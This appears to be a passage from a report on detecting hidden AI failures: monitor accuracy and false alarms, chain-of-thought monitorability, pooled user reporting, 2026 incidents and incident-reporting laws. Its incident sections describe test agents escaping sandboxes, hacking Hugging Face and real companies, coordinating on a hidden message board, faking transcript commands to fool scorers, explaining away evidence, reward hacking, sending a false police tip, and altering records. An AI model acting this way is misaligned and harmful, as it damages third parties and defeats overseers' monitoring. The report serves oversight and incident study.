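The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is a fairly low standard, since the failures employees notice may also be the easiest for a monitor to find. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor missed in open-ended real use. It also said the monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in custom or local setups. If there were 20 million runs, nearly 20,000 could be unmonitored.

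UK AISI had a similar problem with a monitor it built to find cheating in its tests. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating they had found by hand. They treated its results as a lower bound because it might have missed some cases.

A monitor also needs evidence in the transcript. It can detect that an agent deleted a file without permission, but not that a medical summary omits a drug unless it has the patient's record. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes as the agent.

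Reading transcripts also raises privacy concerns. OpenAI's monitor passed only suspicious interactions to people, which limited how much they read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names from stored records may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes still identify the users.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Serious failures are rare, so most of the flags from even a very accurate monitor can be false alarms. Take the company with a million transcripts a day, ten of them bad. Its monitor has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one in every 1,000 good transcripts. The calculation is:

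1. The monitor flags 0.9 × 10 = 9 bad transcripts.
2. It also flags 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000, good ones.
3. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,009 flags, of which 9, or one in 112, are real failures.

If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the company needs 168 hours of review a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. Raising the monitor's recall to 99% would find roughly one more bad transcript a day. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 flags a day.

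A monitor's score in a research paper may not reveal this problem. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, uses a score that multiplies recall by the share of good transcripts that the monitor does not flag. The monitor above would score 0.9 × 0.999, or 0.899. If its false-alarm rate rose to 1%, its score would only fall to 0.891, but reviewers would receive about 10,000 flags a day. The score is useful for comparing how easy different models are to monitor, but a company also needs to know how rare the failures are.

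Adding another stage of review can remove most false alarms. Suppose a slower, more capable monitor rereads the 1,009 flagged transcripts, keeps 90% of the real failures and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. People then receive about 18 flags, eight of them real. Overall recall falls from 90% to 81%, because the second monitor also misses some failures.

The extra monitor may dismiss fewer than 99% of the false alarms, because a good transcript that one monitor wrongly flags is more likely than most to be wrongly flagged by another. If it dismisses only 80% of them, people receive about 208 flags and one in 26 is real, which is still much better than one in 112.

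Reviewers can also get used to dismissing flags. Someone who has just seen 100 false alarms has good reason to expect another, and may give the next transcript only a glance. Suppose attentive reviewers recognise 95% of the real failures they see, but this falls to 50% once they are used to false alarms:

| Arrangement | Flags a day | Real failures flagged | Real failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
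| One monitor, attentive reviewers | 1,009 | 9 | 8.6 |
| One monitor, reviewers used to false alarms | 1,009 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Two monitors, attentive reviewers | 18 | 8.1 | 7.7 |

In this example, the extra monitor discards a tenth of the real flags, but people recognise more failures because they take the remaining flags seriously. The recognition rates are invented, but a company can measure its own by planting known failures among the flags.

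OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about seven a day, which a small team could review carefully. But the number could be low either because failures were rare or because the monitor missed most of them.

Reading unflagged transcripts is a slow way to find out how many failures a monitor misses. In the example, the monitor misses only one bad transcript a day, among nearly a million good ones. If auditors read 3,000 random unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, there could still be as many as about 1,000 missed failures a day, by the rule of three. It therefore makes sense to test monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming as well as auditing current traffic, as OpenAI does.

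### Why written reasoning helps, and why it may stop helping

An agent's actions can be ambiguous. If a programming agent deletes a test that its code keeps failing, it may have done so because the test was faulty or only to get a better result. The agent's chain of thought often shows which. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several competing AI companies and other organisations, called this kind of monitoring a "fragile opportunity".

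Monitoring a model's written reasoning is fragile because the model may not need to write down the steps that matter to a monitor, and may learn to control what it writes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied both possibilities at OpenAI. They found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models produced, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

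OpenAI had published more encouraging results in March 2026. Models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and more training after the initial stage quickly reduced their control. The November study found that reinforcement learning, one form of such training, can increase that control. The effect may depend on the model and the details of the training, so a company can't assume that a good result for one model will hold for the next.

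*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI's safety document for its Astra model, which reports that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models. The commentary argues that OpenAI has no promising substitute for monitoring reasoning, though it acknowledges that the company is investing in other methods. Training mistakes can also make reasoning less informative, as happened when Google accidentally penalised a model for mentioning its shortcuts.

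*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on UK AISI's tests of frontier models, that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Less informative reasoning would also make incidents harder to investigate afterwards. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats such investigations as part of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use.

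Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training a model to keep as much information as possible about its final output in its reasoning. The training does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it does not teach the model to evade a particular monitor. It substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had made harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three safety benchmarks. However, reasoning can reveal what a model is about to do without revealing why, so this training may not expose every motive that matters.

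Monitoring could also continue without readable reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reason in text with models that reason in internal numbers. The researchers gave the models hints, such as a leaked answer, and tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on one. The results depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in text. This is encouraging for developers, who have that access, but much less so for outside auditors. Relying on a hint is only one kind of failure, and Wen and colleagues found that a probe that detects one kind can fail on another.

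### Collecting and pooling reports

A transcript rarely shows what happens to people afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the companies involved may be unable to detect some harms, especially diffuse ones, so finding them depends entirely on reports from the people affected. The evidence may also be spread among the model's developer, a cloud provider and the company that built the product.

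Dai and colleagues propose a more organised system, called aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

1. People who use a particular AI system, or whom it affects, report specific experiences with it.
2. An administrator pools the reports and looks for patterns over time.
3. Certain patterns lead the administrator to take action.

The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a regulator or a campaign group. In one hypothetical example, a hospital collects reports about an AI program that writes medical notes. Staff send in the program's text with their corrections, and patients can report problems. An individual doctor might see only one or two errors from visits about pregnancy complications and dismiss them. If the hospital finds that these errors keep appearing, it tells the developer and gives maternity staff temporary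 guidance.

Pooling reports can also help identify what caused a harm. Investigators use the American system for reporting suspected harm from vaccines to look for events that occur more often than expected. One patient with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, usually can't tell whether a vaccine caused it, but an unusually large number of reports after COVID-19 vaccination gives investigators a reason to look for a link.

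Reports can show misleading patterns when some groups are more likely to report than others. Suppose 10% of a bank's loan applicants are Black, and a campaign group collects 100 complaints about the bank's lending program, 30 of them from Black applicants. If all applicants were equally likely to complain, the group would expect about ten complaints from Black applicants, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But the same figures could arise without discrimination if Black applicants were nearly four times as likely as other applicants to submit a complaint, perhaps because the group had advertised mainly in Black neighbourhoods. The group should therefore use the pattern as a reason to seek an audit of the bank's decisions that compares applicants with similar finances.

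Outside researchers can also report flaws, for instance through bug bounties, which pay people for finding them. Dai and colleagues consider such schemes useful but insufficient, because they typically deal with each flaw separately. Public incident databases are also insufficient, since they rarely include ordinary experiences with a single system.

In June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI in mainstream use that met their definition, so the best evidence for the idea is indirect. In the GPT-4o case, some users posted about poor performance on quantitative tasks, and others provoked bad answers to see what the model would do. A permanent reporting channel could also collect problems too dull for social media, such as a recurring mistake in medical notes, if people noticed and reported them.

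### Matching methods to hidden failures

| Why the failure stays hidden | Methods that address it | What none of them reaches well |
|---|---|---|
| The output looks right | Random audits; test questions for known kinds of failure; AI monitors, if the transcript contains evidence of the mistake | Wrong answers that nobody can check against an independent source |
| The harm comes late or affects a small share of users | Statistical tests for change; AI monitors that cover all use; pooled reports | Slow harm that was present from the start and that no transcript shows |
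| People notice the harm but do not connect it with the AI | Audits that compare decisions across groups; pooled reports compared with the expected number | Harm to people who do not know that an AI system was involved |
| The system behaves differently when someone is observing it | AI monitors and random audits of real work; activation probes | Failures that a system conceals in both its reasoning and its actions during real use |

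## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were found and investigated

In July 2026, first OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies had kept transcripts, so investigators could work out what the agents had done, who had noticed, and which warnings had had no effect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a collection of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have separated them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products, because it wanted to see everything the models could do.

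Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. The agents rarely gave up, though. They found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and they used it to share ideas about cheating. They also reached the internet through the store, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. They obtained login credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.

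Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which a combination of security signals revealed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system that uses an AI model to separate real signals from daily noise. The company cut off the attackers on 13 July, about two days after they got in. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had to run an open model on their own computers because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work.

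When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged odd activity on the company's own network, which staff didn't at first connect with Hugging Face. The following day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them, and it had come across an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July. Identifying whose system it was had taken a week longer than detecting the attack, even though both companies were investigating and one had published what it knew.

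### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. Agents had started leaving messages in the package store during training in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

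The agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before the alert, and they kept it for more than a week. Late on 4 July, their activity overloaded the store and it went down, which led to a second alert and a fuller investigation. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' access, rebuilt the store and blocked the routes they had used. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet through a different weakness and set up a new message board.

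Better detection would not have helped much on 27 June, because staff noticed the failure within a day, attributed it correctly and investigated it. They then judged that ExploitGym could continue, and another 23 days passed before OpenAI blocked it altogether. The repair in early July closed particular routes to the internet, but ExploitGym still had impossible tasks, and the agents still persistently looked for ways around them.

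### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine how the agents behaved. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it, over 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

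OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to steal solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the hidden data they were supposed to retrieve, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended weakness. OpenAI had not set up any such check. If METR is right, keeping solutions out of the agents' reach would not have removed their main reason for the attack. Removing the impossible tasks would help under either explanation.

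Agents also tampered with the evidence because they expected their transcripts to be checked. METR found faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where the transcript showed one command but the computer had run another. These were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

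METR's understanding changed as it got more data. For its first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators had thought one recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one of the main organisers.

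To check how complete the larger set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the messages, though missing parts of transcripts reduced coverage of their activity to a bit over 90%. This is a good test of the search because the sample did not depend on which transcripts OpenAI had chosen.

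Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that METR did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described an act of deception without making clear that it was deceptive. METR's counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than its account of the attacking agents' motives, which relied more on summaries by the agents doing the analysis.

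### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day, staff found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

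All three occurred in security exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online and attacked that instead. It did this in four separate runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
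- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed it, including a scanner at a security company, and Claude had used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. The removal limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic, and nobody traced the package to an AI test at the time. A registry that routinely removes malware has little reason to find out who wrote each piece.

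Anthropic stopped its security tests on the day it began the search and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

A small audit would probably have missed all three incidents. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have needed to check about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. Before the incidents, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

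The July search also missed a batch of transcripts, even though the agents in them had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR's inquiry, before METR had analysed anything. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

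Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check on the search, much like testing it with planted failures. But a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for this search's recall runs from about 40% to 100%. Its recall for unfamiliar incidents could be even lower, because Anthropic had designed the search with these four in mind.

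### A false tip and 20 visa applications

Other Claude agents were meanwhile causing problems on ordinary websites. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude's submission, in which it claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the killer.

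Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out filling in forms, so this was partly a failure of specification.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found it in their records. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they objected strongly to the delay, which they put at two months. Anthropic actually notified them 81 days after the tip. As with the package on PyPI, an automatic filter contained the problem without alerting anyone that an AI company had caused it.

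During Anthropic's tests, agents also sent 20 visa applications through a US State Department website, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). None had been processed when they came to light. One was sent in May and the other 19 in August, after Anthropic had published its first account of agents attacking real systems. The company was tightening its security tests that month but had not fixed the wider problem of agents acting on live websites.

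Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. This should prevent repeats, but it also makes the tests less like real use.

### How long each incident took to find

| Event | When it happened | When someone found it | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
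| OpenAI agents take control of the package store | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | OpenAI, through a security tool and later an outage | 1 day to the alert, 9 to the full extent |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | About 2 days |
| OpenAI's responsibility for that attack | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | Anthropic, searching its records | About 3 months for the earliest |
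| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic, gathering transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
| False tip to police | 18 July | By 7 October | Anthropic | Up to 81 days |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Before anyone processed them | Apparently Anthropic | Unclear |

Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, so nearly all of the delay in finding them came from not looking. The incidents that took longest to find were therefore not necessarily the hardest to detect. If Hugging Face had said nothing, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection, and Anthropic would have had less reason to search.

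### A diagnosis that changed

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) This was reasonable, because Claude had been told that there was no internet access, and in its written reasoning it repeatedly described what it found as part of a simulation. The newest of the three models also stopped when it recognised that a target was real.

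There were already reasons for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the three incidents, which tested what the models had claimed to believe. For Mythos 5, the researchers used several methods:

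1. They restarted the model from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
2. They showed separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, without what had come before. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.
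3. They asked follow-up questions. The model admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.
4. They examined the model's internal activity, which weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

The company concluded that the models had two faults of their own. They interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

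The research model may have stopped its attack in the original run by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in that run's transcript. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Closing the open internet connection would not have been a complete repair, because a model that explains away evidence can also do harm where its operators intend it to have internet access. This happened when UK AISI gave Mythos 5 live internet access for security testing and the model took unauthorised actions there. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reports that after someone challenged an agent in the institute's tests, the agent altered earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity. Anthropic replied that the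 institute had tested its models under deliberately permissive conditions.

The September diagnosis leaves much unresolved. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But in a related simulation of the package incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results might not carry over to real systems. Anthropic had also not yet studied the January incident in the same depth.

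### Faults in training

Anthropic looked for the origins of this behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on environments, each made up of a task and a way of scoring it. If an environment has a loophole or an impossible task, the model can end up practising reward hacking.

Anthropic had known about this problem before the incidents. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training for one model, which had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that didn't mention one. By spring it was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as loopholes, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the models' written reasoning, as had happened in one of Google's runs.

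Some faults survived this clean-up because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the monitors' flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how often this happened, or whether the reviewers had got used to false alarms. The mistake resembles the one OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June, when they received a correct alert but decided that it did not require them to stop anything. Anthropic is tightening its rules for dismissing a flag.

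To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments with known loopholes. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Several public Claude models and the same model before this training misbehaved less. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to attempt serious harm.

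The evidence that faulty environments caused the July incidents is much weaker. In August, Anthropic suspected that they were partly responsible. In September, it reported that it had found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and that such reasoning had not become more common during the training runs it examined. The willingness to cause harm could still have come from faulty environments, even if the habit of explaining away evidence did not.

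OpenAI found clearer signs in its own training records. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had been rewarded for exploiting flaws in its environment, and it exploited them more often as training went on. In one training case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high score. OpenAI discovered these patterns by rereading the models' reasoning after the attack, so the evidence had existed for some time before anyone knew what to search for.

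### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Both companies replayed the incidents to see what their current safeguards would have done. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The anti-hacking filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. A separate filter for dangerous actions by autonomous agents would have blocked two of the three.

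Anthropic's new monitors that read transcripts afterwards performed worse. They missed the Mythos 5 incident, which the company considered the most worrying, because they relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated, and so classified its actions as harmless. Anthropic's staff had accepted the same reasoning in July. The monitors should have given that reasoning less weight and checked whether the addresses were real.

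OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The team could then have prevented the attack by stopping the test. To make such a decision more likely, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't prove within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call team on 27 June would have had to stop ExploitGym.

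These replays cover incidents that the companies already understood, and the accounts do not say how many false alarms the monitors would have raised in ordinary work. A monitor also works only if it is switched on, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that was missing from conversations with contractors. Anthropic had published a risk report in February without noticing the gap, and later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. It considered real-world harm from the gap very unlikely, but concluded that there was now a greater chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us". That is the right way to treat a failure discovered late, because the long delay is evidence about the company's ability to notice others.

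### Comparison with an accident board

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It is independent of the companies and the regulator. By law, its investigators can enter an accident site, take custody of flight recorders, and demand documents and testimony. Airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts, but the board decides the probable cause. It publishes its own report and can recommend changes, but it cannot order them.

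METR had none of these legal powers at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. METR could ask for more data and talk to staff, and it praised how readily OpenAI helped. But it could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

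OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a description of the scope and terms. For example, it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. That is some reassurance, but readers have to trust METR on this. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting, it had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An air accident board can write bluntly without this concern, because airlines cannot refuse an investigation.

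According to The Decoder's summary, METR had said that an investigation should establish what happened, how the agents reasoned, whether training had caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry might take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could supply basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was a narrower one that did not cover the training, the fixes, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards or the company's handling of the incident. The main public explanation of why the alerts in June and July failed to prevent the attack therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

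The narrow scope did allow METR to publish on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. The transport board usually takes a year or more to finish a major investigation, though it often releases preliminary facts within about a month. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a thorough report that took two years would describe models that few people still used.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

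An accident board normally begins with a crash that everyone knows about. Before 24 July, neither Anthropic nor the two victims it later reached knew that Anthropic's agents had broken into anything. To find failures like these, a board would also need the power to search companies' records, or to make companies search them, when nobody has reported an accident.

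## Reporting laws and regulators' responses

An air accident board has the legal power to demand a company's records, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves what to tell the public about their agents. Some laws require AI companies to report incidents. Nearly all of these duties begin when the company discovers the incident, and the longest delays of 2026 came before discovery.

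### Who must report what

California has the main American law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
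2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

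The report need only give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to report, but only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Smaller developers of such models must also report, but they don't face this fine.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect at the start of 2027. Both laws use essentially the same definition as California but allow only 72 hours for reporting, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

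The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan. Under both articles, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review.

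| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | State | Binding from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | State | Binding from 2027 |
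| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days from awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

A biased lending program could fall under Article 73, because discrimination can breach fundamental rights. The American laws would not cover it, and they would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery either unless it had come close to causing mass casualties.

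### Duties to look for failures

A few provisions do require companies to look for failures. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. This is the clearest legal duty to monitor actively, and it would apply even if nobody had complained. The amendment postponed it in practice, along with Article 73.

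For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models and assess serious risks. The EU's code of practice explains how to comply. Under the code, developers should keep gathering information after release, for example through user feedback, reporting channels and bug bounties. They should also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The code adds reporting deadlines that Article 55 lacks, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they are obeying the law.

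California takes a less direct approach. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies critical safety incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must follow that framework and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company could therefore be fined for failing to search all its transcripts every week only if it had promised to do so.

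How quickly a company finds a hidden failure depends on how often it searches and what share of the failures each search catches. None of these provisions sets a minimum for either. A developer could satisfy the European code with good reporting channels and still miss agents breaking into computers whose owners never notice.

SB 53 also makes it safer for employees to report dangers that their company is unwilling to report. Developers may not punish employees responsible for managing these risks for warning the authorities of a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were scanning the network and using a message board. An employee who thought the response inadequate might have used such a channel, but only after recognising how serious the danger was.

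### The American guidance of October 2026

The federal government had no reporting law to apply after the summer's incidents, but it asked companies to report anyway. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the government's response. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications its agents had sent, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for disclosing incidents and remedying harm. The next day, three agencies published voluntary guidance.

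*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is guidance from NIST (the national standards institute), NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for advanced AI, and the guidance concerns agents that already exist.

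The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits set by their operator. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

Under the guidance, a control incident is one where the AI is the source of the problem, while a cybersecurity incident is one where a computer system is the target. An agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page is not the primary cause of a control incident, because someone told it what to do. One event can be both kinds of incident, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment has caused a control incident even if it didn't break into a computer system.

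This definition is much broader than California's. The events of 26 June, when OpenAI's agents took control of a package store, would probably have qualified. That was more than two weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hoefer thinks the visa applications also look like control incidents. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is less clear because Anthropic had not forbidden Claude to fill in forms, but the reference to implicit limits may cover it.

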